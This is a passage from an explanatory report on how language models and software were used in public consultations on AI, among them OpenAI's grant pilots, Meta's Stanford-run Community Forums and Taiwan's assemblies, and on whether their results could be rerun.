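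OpenAI describes this as support of "over 72%" across the parties. Two of the nine party figures are exactly 72%, so "at least 72%" would be more accurate. The result is still impressive for vaccines, which the team chose because they divide Americans. Support for individual clauses was less even. In the medical guidelines, the doctor's ranking of sources got 64%, compared with 81% for a clause requiring the AI to say clearly that it is not a qualified medical professional.

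Actual support is probably lower than measured, because the sample was unusually enthusiastic about AI. In the final vote on medical advice, 31 per cent of participants were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10 per cent in a Pew Research Center survey of Americans. The guidelines had the support of 87 per cent of the excited participants and 54 per cent of the concerned ones. Adjusting the sample to Pew's proportions lowers overall support from 75 per cent to about 66. Konya and colleagues estimate that it could be as much as 10 per cent lower than they measured.

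None of this depends on trusting GPT-4, however, because the public voted on the finished text after the organisers, the experts and other participants had all had a chance to change it. If GPT-4 misread what people said in the first discussion, the guidelines may have left out something important, but people still supported what was included. In Democratic Fine-Tuning, by contrast, participants voted on GPT-4's stories without anyone editing them first.

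Finally, GPT-4 compared every clause with every article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and classed each pair as consistent, neutral or conflicting. It found no conflicts and rated between 13 and 27 per cent of the pairs as consistent, depending on the topic. This is weak evidence that the guidelines respect human rights, because it rests on one model's classifications, but it is easy to check. The medical guidelines have 11 clauses and the Declaration has 30 articles, so a person could read all 330 pairs in a day or two.

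### Rappler and Whisper

Rappler, the Philippine news organisation, held focus groups online and in person. It had trouble transcribing Hiligaynon and other Philippine languages because, according to OpenAI, speech recognition "tools like Whisper" work less well in some languages than in others. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear which tools and versions Rappler tried.

Whisper did its job less well than GPT-4 did its own, but it will be easier to use again. Its weights are public, so researchers can run it without the API and train it further on Hiligaynon recordings without asking OpenAI.

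Most people checking Rappler's work would do better to give the recordings to a newer speech recognition model and have a Hiligaynon speaker correct the result, because an exact rerun would reproduce many of the same mistakes. Rerunning Whisper with the old weights would help if a summary of the focus groups left out a complaint, because it could show whether the complaint was already missing from the transcript.

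### OpenAI's Collective Alignment team

In January 2024, OpenAI published the lessons of the grant programme and announced that it was forming a Collective Alignment team. The team's researchers and engineers would build a system for collecting public input and encoding it into OpenAI's models, and would run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. OpenAI also reported that some participants had felt nervous about AI being used to write policy and wanted to know when and how a process used AI.

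Teddy Lee, a product manager on the new team, described its work in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), a talk posted that April. He said the team was already building the system and was bringing several grant prototypes into the way OpenAI develops and releases models. In his overview, he did not say which models would collect or process the public's views. He said OpenAI wanted those views partly to earn trust, but also because they could make ChatGPT more useful in places where people have different values, and so help OpenAI sell it there. For example, he said, bedtime stories might put more emphasis on respect for elders in parts of Asia.

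Lee also distinguished between giving people access to AI and giving them a say in decisions about it. A free version of a chatbot gives people access, he argued, but it can disappear if somebody else decides whether to keep it, and he said the same of the tools companies offer to developers. Similarly, the grant teams could build on GPT-4, but OpenAI alone decided when to retire it.

### What can be repeated

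The Democratic Fine-Tuning interviews could not be rerun exactly even if GPT-4 were still available, because participants' old answers would not fit if the model generated different questions. A researcher with the full conversations could still rerun the later steps by giving a new model the old prompts, which are in the team's open-source repository, and checking whether it writes similar values cards or merges them into a similar number of values. The paper prints only one conversation, so this depends on what the Meaning Alignment Institute included in its open data on participants' contributions.

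A substitute model could write new stories too, but the old votes would not apply to them, so the only convincing test for the moral graph is a fresh round. This would be fairly easy to run, since half of the participants finished within 15 minutes and they used an average of about 35,000 tokens each. The organisers should randomly assign people to one of two interviewing models. If the two groups produce similar graphs, the choice of interviewer probably matters little. If they don't, a difference from the 2023 graph could come from either the new model or a change in public opinion.

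Collective Dialogues is a much better candidate for a substitute rerun. Konya and colleagues published their code and data, and GPT-4 helped draft the guidelines from answers that people had already written. A researcher can have a new model draft clauses from the same answers and look for important ideas missing from the original guidelines. Repeating the human rights check is even easier because both texts are public. Neither test would be an exact rerun, because OpenAI has retired GPT-4. Redoing the vote predictions would also require the model inside Remesh.

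A new round of Collective Dialogues would take two weeks and cost about $10,000 for recruitment, if the organisers can use Remesh or adapt the process to another platform. The participants seem to have wanted more rounds, since all three sets of guidelines include a clause calling for regular updates as AI changes, and on average 85 per cent of voters supported it.

The focus group transcription can be rerun only if Rappler kept the recordings. A researcher could then do an exact rerun of any transcription that used Whisper, provided they know the version and settings, or a substitute rerun with a better model. Deliberation at Scale is harder to repeat because its software facilitated live conversations. A new model can process recordings of those calls, but it can't change what people said, so testing it as a facilitator requires new participants.

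## Moderating video discussions: Meta's Community Forums

Meta's Community Forums, like Deliberation at Scale, used software to run live video conversations. But their published results are mostly percentages from questionnaires that participants filled in before and after talking, so a language model had fewer chances to affect those results than in the projects that relied on GPT-4.

### Deliberative Polling

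The forums follow a method called Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s. He wanted to know what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. The organisers survey a representative sample and send everyone a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and choose questions for a panel of experts, who answer them in front of all the groups. Then everyone takes the survey again. Participants don't have to agree on anything, and moderators may not give opinions or correct false statements.

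Organisers usually survey a control group as well, which answers the same questions twice but doesn't join the discussions. They can then estimate the effect of taking part:

$$\text{effect} = (P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here *P* is support for a proposal among participants and *C* is support in the control group. If support starts at 40 per cent in both groups and rises to 55 per cent among participants and 45 per cent in the control group, the event accounts for about 10 points of the participants' 15-point rise. The other five may come from something else, such as that week's news.

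### The forums of 2023 and 2024

Meta chose the four countries for the October 2023 forum, and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people there. About a third were interested in taking part. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stanford invited 3,974 of them, 1,545 took part, and 1,108 others formed the control group. The participants considered 38 proposals over a weekend. The table shows the percentage in favour of three of the proposals before and after the forum.

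| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Chatbots should tell users that they are bots with every answer | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |

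Participants wanted chatbot companies to be open with users, but many decided that a reminder with every answer was too much. Some of the increases in support came from people who had been undecided. In Germany, the share who wanted informational chatbots to give consistent, predictable answers rose from 63 to 75 per cent, while "don't know" fell from 14 to 3 per cent and opposition hardly changed.

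Chang and colleagues consider the results generalisable to each country's population. That may be too confident, because participants came from panels that people sign up for, and fewer than one in ten of those interviewed took part. YouGov weighted the answers to match the population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this would not correct for participants being more or less interested in AI than the population.

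Meta's summary of the forum doesn't fully match the published tables. Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions. The largest change in the tables of proposals by country is 16.1 percentage points. The 20.5 probably comes from the knowledge test, where it is the largest increase in correct answers to a question about chatbot "hallucinations" (false statements they make up). Broxmeyer also reported growing agreement that chatbots should be able to use past conversations if the user is informed. Support rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany.

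The 887 participants in the October 2024 forum came from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They discussed how AI agents should interact with users and how far the agents should act on their own initiative, weighing trade-offs involving consent, transparency and humanlike behaviour. The organisers recruited separately in each country, so Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) treats the event as five independent deliberations. The control group had 1,033 people.

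### What the platform automates

Stanford's platform puts participants in video rooms, ideally of 8 to 15 people, with no human moderator. A recorded voice introduces each topic. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), who all worked on the platform, describe its rules in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*.

To speak, a participant clicks a button and joins a queue that everyone can see. The developers also considered a queue that gave some people priority to even out speaking time. It was slightly fairer, but people in early tests preferred a queue they could understand.

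The software also divides the time among topics. Suppose 30 minutes remain for three topics that the organisers consider equally important. The first topic gets 10 minutes. Participants can vote to move on early, and if they don't, the software ends the topic after 12 minutes, or 120 per cent of its allotted time. The other two then get about 9 minutes each.

| Task | Rule | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
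| Speaking order | First come, first served | Queue |
| Length of turns | 45 seconds, or 15 for an interruption | Timer |
| Prompting quiet people | Usually after 3 minutes without speaking, or after 20 seconds of silence in the room | Timer; language-processing software for some of the wording |
| Changing topic | More than half of those who respond, and at least two people, agree | Vote count and timer |
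| Transcription | Continuous | Speech recognition |
| Flagging abuse | A listed word or a high toxicity score | Word list and scoring model |
| Questions for experts | Participants propose, edit and rank them | Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher people rank it |

Most of these rules need no AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* calls the platform "AI-assisted", which is therefore more accurate than Meta's term, "AI-moderated".

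### Where the platform uses AI

Speech recognition matters most because two other functions need its transcripts. One is abuse detection. For years the platform sent transcripts to the Perspective API, a service from Google and Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity. If the score is high or someone uses a listed word, the software asks the other people in the room for their view and passes the result to a human supervisor. According to Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020), an earlier version muted a speaker for a few minutes if a majority found them offensive.

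The other function is choosing arguments for prompts. Since May 2022, some prompts to quiet participants have mentioned the briefing argument their group has discussed least. Gelauff and colleagues attribute this to "natural language processing" and don't name a model. The software selects from arguments that people wrote and checked beforehand, so if it makes a mistake, someone gets a prompt about an argument the group has already covered.

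The provider of the platform's speech recognition is less clear. According to Stanford HAI, the platform used a Google tool in 2020. Gelauff and colleagues record an upgrade to "a newer model" in April 2025 but name neither model. Google's tool may therefore have transcribed both Meta forums, though neither source confirms it.

In April 2025, after both forums, Stanford added a feature that groups similar questions from different rooms and can write a new question to represent each group. Gelauff and colleagues do not mention Llama, Meta's family of language models, in their account of the platform. Democracy Technologies, a publication that observed the 2023 forum, mentions Llama 2 in its report, but only as a model that the results might influence.

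*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, 2024) compared a model's ratings of other conversations on the platform with those of eight people. The model rated each contribution from 1 to 5 on qualities such as novelty and how well the speaker justified a point. It came closer to the average of the other human ratings than a single person did, but groups of three people did better than the model on every measure. The ratings also suggested that people who spoke after a prompt made contributions about as good as anyone else's.

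*Beyond Polarization* (2026) applies a similar method to Shaping Our Future, another deliberation on the platform, because its transcripts could be matched to participants' survey answers. The paper also uses data from Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums, but it does not describe using a language model to analyze those transcripts. The percentages in Stanford's 2023 report come from the surveys and can be calculated without transcripts.

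### Forty-five seconds of silence

The simple rules also caused problems. The observer from Democracy Technologies saw many participants finish speaking without realising that they could end their turn early. The group then sat in silence until the 45 seconds were up. If ten people each speak for 15 seconds and let the timer run out, five minutes of a seven-and-a-half-minute round are silent. A human moderator would have called on the next person. Some participants also kept their cameras off and said nothing, despite repeated prompts.

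The observer visited only a few rooms, so it is hard to know how common the silences were. Democracy Technologies also gives the number of participants as "over 800", perhaps because Stanford had planned for 200 in each country. But the observer saw the silences first-hand and also described many substantive discussions.

Awkward discussions may not have affected the results much. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to one of three formats: an in-person meeting with a human moderator, an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or Stanford's platform with no human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. A trial in Nepal mostly confirmed this with an audio-only version of the platform. Both studies are still under review. They compare whole formats, so they can't show what any single feature of the platform contributes.

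A software fault later disabled one of those features. From February 2025 to February 2026, the platform did not show participants any prompts to speak, although its logs recorded them as shown. The platform normally skips some prompts at random so that researchers can measure whether they work. Anyone who used that year's logs to measure this would be comparing two groups that both got no prompt, and might wrongly conclude that prompts don't work.

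### The platform and its sponsors

Two of Meta's forums took place within that year, both without working prompts. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Another 550 people in the same two countries discussed wearable devices that month, according to Meta.

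This supports the view that Meta's forums depended less on a language model than on Stanford's platform and a sponsor's money. The platform isn't open source, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Stanford Online Deliberation Platform*, so another team would need Stanford's cooperation to use it. It also relies on outside companies, but Stanford has been able to replace them. In March 2025 it moved the video and audio from Twilio to Amazon Chime, and in May 2026 it replaced the Perspective API with a scoring service on its own servers. These changes might affect sound quality or which remarks get flagged, but they don't change what a survey answer means.

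Meta has been less important to the platform than Stanford has. By the end of 2025, more than 30,000 people had used it, including participants in Taiwan's 2024 assembly, for events on subjects such as Chile's constitution and waste management in Tunisia. For Meta's own forums, however, Democracy Technologies reports that the company's generative AI and governance teams set the topics together with Stanford. A new sponsor could use the same method to ask different questions.

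### Rerunning a forum

As with Deliberation at Scale, nobody can rerun the live conversations exactly, but a researcher with the individual answers and YouGov's weights could recalculate every survey percentage without any AI. Others have already reused the results. *DeliberationBench* (2026), for example, uses the answers of the 393 American participants to judge whether language models influence people's views the way deliberation does.

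Rerunning the transcription and abuse flags exactly would require the recordings and the original software, and Stanford has since replaced both the speech recogniser and the toxicity scorer. If Stanford has kept the recordings and can share them, newer software could be run on them instead. This could show whether the original software missed abuse or misheard speakers of one language more often than another. It couldn't change the survey results, although a participant wrongly flagged in 2023 may have spoken less afterwards.

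A fresh round is the most practical option and would reveal more here than in most of the other pilots. Because a Deliberative Poll starts with a survey, researchers could put the 2023 questions to a new sample and compare the two pre-discussion surveys to see how opinion has changed. They could then use a survey after the discussions and a new control group to test whether discussion still moves people in the same direction. The platform has changed since 2023, but Gelauff and colleagues list the main changes by month, so researchers can account for them.

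If Stanford's platform were unavailable, the organisers could use ordinary video calls with human moderators, as one arm of the Finnish trial did. Moderating the 2023 forum's 166 groups this way would be expensive, but a forum in one country with 200 people, the number Stanford first planned for, would need about 20 moderators.

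## Grouping and summarising comments: Taiwan's alignment assemblies

Taiwan held its March 2024 assembly on the same Stanford platform that Meta used. In 2023, however, much of the public's input came as short written statements on Polis, and a tool called Talk to the City sorted and summarised them. The tool is open source, but it sent the statements to GPT-4, so nobody can now repeat its work exactly.

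### Three consultations

It is easy to confuse three consultations from this period, because either Taiwan's digital ministry or Taiwanese civic technologists helped run each of them.

| | Ministry's consultation | Recursive Public | Information integrity assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July to September 2023 | 2023, report in November | 23 March 2024 |
| Participants | 403 online voters by 1 August, 95 people at workshops | 528 international, 327 young people, 212 in Taiwan | 447 |
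| Question | How should Taiwan respond to generative AI? | What should AI governance deal with first, and should AI adapt to local culture? | How should large platforms use AI to protect the integrity of information? |
| Tools | Polis, Talk to the City | Polis, Talk to the City, Claude.ai | Stanford's platform |
| Model named | "gpt-4", for extracting claims | GPT-4 and Claude, no versions | None |

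The ministry (moda) began the 2023 consultation through its Ideathon, a competition for ideas. Some of the Polis statements are about prizes and Photoshop because the organisers also had to decide how to treat entries made with AI. According to a draft results page by moda, people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements by 1 August. A team from National Chengchi University then chose six workshop topics, partly from the statements that divided voters. One of those statements was that people can trust the government's use of AI in its work. Only 48 people had voted on it, with 36 per cent agreeing and 35 per cent disagreeing.

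At the workshops, facilitators wrote keywords on sticky notes and drew up each table's recommendations. More than 60 per cent of the participants worked in digital technology or design. The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research organisation, made the Talk to the City report from the consultation's open data. The report seems to have been an extra way to read the comments, since the university team based its topics on the Polis results, news and research.

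Recursive Public, one of OpenAI's grant projects, brought together vTaiwan (a community of civic technologists), the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute. International participants set priorities for AI governance, while young people and a Taiwanese group discussed whether AI's answers on subjects such as women's rights should depend on local law and culture. The comments processed with Talk to the City were in English and came from the international group, according to Cui, a vTaiwan member who co-wrote the project's report. Human analysts summarised the Taiwanese discussion.

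For the 2024 assembly, the Ministry of Digital Affairs sent 200,000 text messages and received 1,760 valid responses, from which the organisers selected participants. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 436 people completed the surveys before and after the event. Each group chose two questions for a panel of experts, and the ministry condensed the groups' questions into ten concerns, such as how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies. In its account, the ministry doesn't name a model or say whether software helped condense the questions.

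Tang, the digital minister at the time, later described a rule that "AI only facilitates". In SayIt's *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024), a transcript from 9 May 2024, one of the Taiwanese speakers mentions automatic summaries that participants could correct during the discussion. The same speaker says the team was also working with the AI Objectives Institute on using Talk to the City to analyse whole transcripts, a job that used to take senior researchers about a month. The conversation took place almost seven weeks after the assembly, so this analysis may have been planned rather than finished.

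### How Talk to the City works

Polis clusters people who vote alike, without using the statements' meaning, while Talk to the City clusters statements with similar meanings. In 2023 Polis divided the Taiwanese voters into three groups, and Talk to the City divided their comments into four topics.

The table shows the process as Devine and colleagues describe it for 2023.

| Step | What happens | What does the work |
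|---|---|---|
| Extract | Each comment becomes one or more short claims | Closed language model |
| Embed | Each claim becomes a vector, a long list of numbers | Embedding model, not named |
| Cluster | Claims with similar vectors form groups | Statistical software |
| Label | Each group gets a title | Closed language model, or a person |
| Summarise | Each group gets a paragraph | Closed language model, or a person |
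| Link back | Readers can open a group and see its claims | Ordinary software |

During extraction, the model rewrites comments as short claims of a similar form, because people write in different styles and often make several points at once. Devine and colleagues see this as a way to reduce manual editing.

An embedding model then gives each claim a vector, so that claims with similar meanings get similar numbers. A common way to compare two vectors, *u* and *v*, is cosine similarity:

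$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the claim "keep a person at the counter" gets the vector (0.9, 0.1), "have a clerk check the answers" gets (0.8, 0.3) and "chatbots work at night" gets (0.1, 0.9). The similarity between the first two claims, which are both about staff, is 0.97, and between the first and third it is 0.22. The software would group the first two together.

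Clustering needs no language model. The UMAP algorithm reduces the long vectors to a few dimensions, and HDBSCAN and spectral clustering then group the resulting points. Reproducing the groups requires the same vectors and settings, so a researcher who has to replace the embedding model may get different groups even from identical claims.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs provides the code and prompt for the extraction step of its report, but identifies the model only as "gpt-4". Devine and colleagues name GPT-4 and Claude as examples of the models used in the process, but don't say which model did which step.

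By May 2024 GPT-4 had a larger role. According to the AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card*, it was the default model for extracting, clustering, merging and summarising views, again with no snapshot named. The person making a report could edit the prompt for each step, set the number of clusters and suggest their themes. Two people could therefore get different topics from the same comments and model, so anyone repeating a report from this period would need a record of those choices as well as the published code.

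### How extraction and labels change the result

Suppose a town asks residents about the chatbot on its website. Three people submit comments, and 100 others vote on each of them.

| Comment | Agree | Disagree | Claim in version A | Claim in version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chatbots are fine for permits, but keep a person at the counter." | 80 | 20 | Keep a person at the counter | Chatbots are fine for permits |
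| "A clerk should check what the chatbot tells people." | 75 | 25 | Clerks should check answers | Clerks should check answers |
| "It answered me at midnight, which was great." | 40 | 60 | Chatbots are useful at night | Chatbots are useful at night |

In version A, two of the three claims are about staff, so the largest group might be titled "Human oversight". In version B, two of the three praise chatbots, so the largest group might be titled "Benefits of chatbots". An official might hire a clerk after reading version A but expand the chatbot after reading version B, even though the votes are the same and both versions use a claim that the first resident made.

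The label can mislead even when the extraction is sound. If the model labels the largest group in version A "Distrust of chatbots", the official will think residents oppose the chatbot, although a resident accepts it for permits in the most popular comment.

A more accurate model would extract both claims from the first comment, but the town would still have only one set of votes for the two of them. Eighty people agreed with the combination, and some of them might have rejected either claim on its own.

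The ministry's Talk to the City report split some Polis statements into separate comments. One statement, which had 94 per cent support among 155 voters, said that AI is blurring the boundary between human and machine-made work and called for an examination of intellectual property and legal responsibility. The report puts the observation in a cluster about the future and the call in a cluster about law. Another statement, with 55 per cent support, held that people exaggerate the dangers of new technology and that nobody needs to understand how it works in order to use it. The report presents its two halves as separate "representative comments". Although these comments are in quotation marks, they are fragments extracted by the software, so readers who want the participants' own words have to go back to Polis.

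Readers could also misunderstand the percentages in the report. The cluster about the future has 61 arguments, "40% of total", which means 40 per cent of the 151 extracted claims. It doesn't mean that 40 per cent of participants held these views or thought them important. A person who made four points in one comment could count four times, while someone who only voted would not count at all. Similarly, in one summary "the participants" called for internet users to register under their real names, but that paragraph alone doesn't show how many people wanted this.

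### How often the summaries are wrong

The AI Objectives Institute tested Talk to the City on interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. Of 529 extracted claims, reviewers removed 26 (4.91 per cent) or flagged them as inaccurate or miscategorised. After corrections, they had to remove 15 (2.84 per cent). The interviewer found the topics sensible, but the model sometimes used words the community avoids, such as "convict".

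This is a fairly low error rate for a tool that usually costs less than $10 per 100 paragraph-long responses. But it covers only the claims the model extracted, so it doesn't count anything interviewees said that the model overlooked. In other reports, the institute found that up to 10 per cent of the extracted opinions were repetitive or under the wrong topic.

Recursive Public has a clearer error, which anyone can find without a model. The team gave the young people's discussion to Claude, and the resulting table sorts 54 statements into three themes with these totals:

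| Theme | Statements | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should follow universal principles | 25 | 281 | 86 |
| AI should adapt to local context | 17 | 255 | 104 |
| AI should be carefully regulated | 12 | 186 | 13 |

The last column adds up to 203, but 207 people disagreed with the single statement that ChatGPT should give different answers on women's rights in different countries. The figures can't be vote totals, and there is no explanation in the table of what else they might be. Devine and colleagues report "strong alignment" between Claude's summary and their analysts' own. That may be true of the themes, but somebody deciding between universal and local rules would probably look at the numbers first.

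The ministry's account of the 2024 assembly also has a misleading summary, though there is no evidence that a model wrote it. The overview reports that 85 per cent of citizens thought large platforms should regulate themselves more and take primary responsibility for the integrity of information. In the detailed results, 86.2 per cent gave primary responsibility to the government. At least 71 per cent must have agreed with both, so the assembly did not clearly prefer self-regulation. The recommendations also leave out the largest fall in support for any proposal. The share of citizens who wanted platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data fell from about 83 per cent before the discussions to 55.6 per cent afterwards.

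Such summaries can affect legislation. In the SayIt transcript, a Taiwanese speaker says the assembly's three main suggestions were already in the draft Anti-Fraud Act. The ministry says only that the draft is consistent with what the public and the companies said. Publishing the survey figures let readers correct the overview, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### The role of TAIDE

A local model could have made Taiwan less dependent on OpenAI. The obvious candidate was TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, which Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council developed with public money. Chuang and Chen, in DIGITIMES Asia, describe a 7-billion-parameter version based on Meta's open-weight Llama 2.

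No account of the three consultations mentions TAIDE being used to sort or summarise comments. The ministry instead wanted to use public input to help train a Taiwanese model. After the 2023 workshops, moda announced that it would use the discussions "to adjust the language model", but did not name the model. The speaker in the May 2024 transcript said the ministry had used the discussions to write a constitution for TAIDE and to build reward models, which score answers by how well people are likely to receive them.

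If so, the workshops affected how a public model behaves, much as the American consultation did for Anthropic's chatbot. But one remark in a conversation is weak evidence, and the claim remains unconfirmed. Testing it would require the constitution, the training examples and two versions of TAIDE, one trained with the public's input and one without.

Another SayIt transcript contains a proposal to use a local model for the summarising itself. Organisers would ask people how they expected a summary to represent them, then use the answers to train a model that understood local conversations better. This would suit a consultation in Taiwan, where a model might otherwise miss cultural references or nuances of Mandarin, but the proposal was for a future tool, not the one used in 2023.

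### Later summarising tools

Newer tools do much the same job as Talk to the City, but for a rerun they differ mainly in which models they accept. Sensemaker, from Google's technology unit Jigsaw, sorts comments into topics and summarises them, and can use votes to identify agreement. Its code is open source, but Jigsaw built it to use Google's closed Gemini models through Google Cloud. Developers can connect a different model with some extra programming, but a city that uses Sensemaker as supplied would depend on Google instead of OpenAI.

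*Large language model topic modelling* works with closed models through Google, Microsoft's Azure or Amazon Bedrock, but can also run the open-weight models Gemma 3 4B or GPT-OSS 20B on the user's own computer.

### What can be rerun

The ministry's 2023 report cannot be rerun exactly because OpenAI has retired both GPT-4 snapshots that could have done the extraction. A rerun with a substitute model would be easy, since the Polis report is public, the ministry provides the extraction prompt, and the AI Objectives Institute publishes its code. A researcher could give the statements to a new model several times and see which statements it splits and whether similar topics emerge. The August count was only 126 statements, so the researcher could also read them all in about an hour. That would test the summary's fairness better than asking a second model.

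Changing one step at a time would help the researcher tell which step caused a difference. If the old claims are available, the researcher can first make new vectors and clusters from them. If the topics stay similar, they can then replace the extraction model too. The Polis groups need no substitute, since they come from the votes alone.

Recursive Public cannot be rerun exactly, because its report gives no model versions and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic still offers the GPT-4 and Claude models of 2023. Much of the work on the international discussion can still be checked, though. For example, anyone with the votes can repeat the step that reduced 389 statements to 250, in which the team kept only statements with more than five votes on which at least 75 per cent of voters gave the same answer.

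A human analyst named and described Recursive Public's nine clusters. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might have described them differently, and that one cluster, on democracy and security, was probably two. A new analyst could test this by describing the original clusters without seeing the old names. Claude's summary of the young people's discussion is suitable for a substitute rerun if the researcher calculates the vote totals separately.

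Researchers with the individual answers and weights can recalculate the 2024 assembly's survey results, as they can for Meta's forums. But the ministry doesn't say how it arrived at the ten concerns, so there is no known procedure to rerun. Someone with the 44 groups' questions, about 88 at two per group, could still make a new list by hand or with a model and compare it with the ministry's.

All three consultations could be rerun. Rerunning the information integrity assembly would show most clearly how opinion has changed, because its organisers recruited from random phone numbers and, like Meta's organisers, began with a survey. The 2023 consultations relied mainly on volunteers and invited participants, so a different result today could simply mean that different people took part.

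## Choosing a few statements to represent many people: Generative Social Choice

Generative Social Choice, one of the projects in OpenAI's grant programme, turns many written opinions into a short list of statements, called a slate. Each statement represents an equal share of the participants, whereas Talk to the City measured its topics by counting claims.

A language model writes statements and predicts who would agree with them, and an algorithm selects which ones to keep. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) prove that the selected set is representative if the model does both tasks perfectly. They also tested how well GPT-4 and, in a later version of the paper, GPT-4o do these tasks.

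### What a fair slate looks like

Suppose 100 residents write to their city about a park. Sixty want it left alone, 20 want a playground and 20 want a car park. A slate of the five most popular statements could say five times that the park should be left alone, since 60 people would agree with each version. A slate with one statement per view would make the three views look equally common. A proportional slate of five has three statements for the first group and one for each of the others.

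Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has long dealt with problems like this, but it usually assumes that the options exist before anyone votes. Fish and colleagues give the example of the Brexit referendum, where a compromise might have had more support than either option on the ballot. Polis can only pick from statements that participants wrote, whereas a language model can write new ones. Nobody has voted on those new statements, so the model also has to predict the votes.

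### The two queries

The algorithm sends the model two kinds of query. In a discriminative query, DISC(*i*, *α*), the model predicts how person *i* would rate statement *α*. The correct answer is *u<sub>i</sub>*(*α*), the rating the person would really give.

A generative query asks for a new statement. It specifies a group of people, *S*, and a number, *r*, and the ideal answer is the statement whose *r*-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible:

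$$\mathrm{GEN}(S, r) = \arg\max_{\alpha} \; \max\nolimits_{(r)} \{u_i(\alpha) : i \in S\}$$

Suppose five people would rate one statement 4, 4, 1, 0 and 0, and another 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1. If *r* is 2, the first statement wins, because its second-highest rating is 4. If *r* is 4, the second wins by 3 to 0. Raising *r* therefore shifts the choice from statements that suit a few people closely towards ones that many people can accept.

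### Five statements for 100 people

With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The algorithm first requests a statement whose 20th-highest rating among all 100 people is as high as possible. It then uses discriminative queries to predict everyone's rating, assigns the statement to the 20 people with the highest predictions, and sets those people aside. It repeats this with the remaining 80, then 60, then 40. In the fifth round, only 20 people are left, so the last statement is chosen to make the lowest rating among them as high as possible.

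Setting people aside keeps the slate proportional. In the park example, three statements about leaving the park alone represent all 60 people who want that, so the other two statements have to suit other people.

### The guarantee and its limits

Fish and colleagues call the property they prove balanced justified representation. In the example, it means that the participants can be divided equally among the five statements so that no 20 of them share a certain complaint. The complaint is that they would all rate some missing statement at, say, 3 or higher, while each of them has a statement that they rate below 3. In general, for *n* people and *k* statements, there must be no group *S*, statement *α* and rating *θ* such that

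$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \;\text{ and }\; u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \;\text{ for every } i \in S$$

where *ω*(*i*) is the statement assigned to person *i*.

The proof starts with any 20 people who would all rate a missing statement at 3 or higher, and the first round in which the algorithm sets one of them aside. All 20 were still there when that round began, so the model could have returned the missing statement, which has a 20th-highest rating of at least 3. The statement it did return must also have a 20th-highest rating of at least 3. Everyone set aside in that round, including at least one of the 20, therefore rates the statement chosen to represent them at 3 or higher.

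However, a group of 20 meets this rule if just one of its members is satisfied. The other 19 may end up with statements they dislike, because they are too few to claim a statement of their own. Fish and colleagues considered a stronger rule, under which no 20 people could all prefer a missing statement to the ones they have, but they found that no slate meets it for some combinations of opinions.

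The proof also assumes that the model can process everyone's opinions at once, but prompt length is limited. With 100 people and five statements, no method can guarantee a representative slate if each generative query covers at most 16 people. The model might return a statement that only those 16 people like. Five such statements would satisfy at most 80 people, and the other 20 might all have liked a statement that the model never wrote.

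Fish and colleagues consider such cases contrived, since real opinions overlap. They prove that random samples of participants are enough if opinions are not too complex, and that the sample size needed doesn't depend on how many people take part. But the formula in their proof requires well over 10,000 people per sample for a slate of five. Smaller samples may work in practice, but this theorem doesn't cover them.

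### The 2023 pilot: GPT-4 and personalised chatbots

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the team surveyed 100 US residents, balanced by age, gender and race, about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. Participants answered four questions in their own words and rated six example statements by how well each captured their opinion, from "not at all" (0) to "perfectly" (4).

The team used two variants of GPT-4. GPT-4-32k, which accepted prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, wrote the statements. All 100 people's answers together exceeded that limit, so a language model had to condense them first. The predictions came from the GPT-4 base model, which is GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it on human feedback to make it a better assistant.

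The base model was useful because it gave the team the probability of each possible rating, which OpenAI did not then provide for the assistant version. If the model gave "mostly" (3) a probability of 60 per cent and "perfectly" (4) a probability of 40 per cent, the team recorded a prediction of 3.4. Such decimals make ties very unlikely when the algorithm picks the top 20 people. Fish and colleagues also cite evidence that training on human feedback can bias a model towards the opinions of certain demographic groups.

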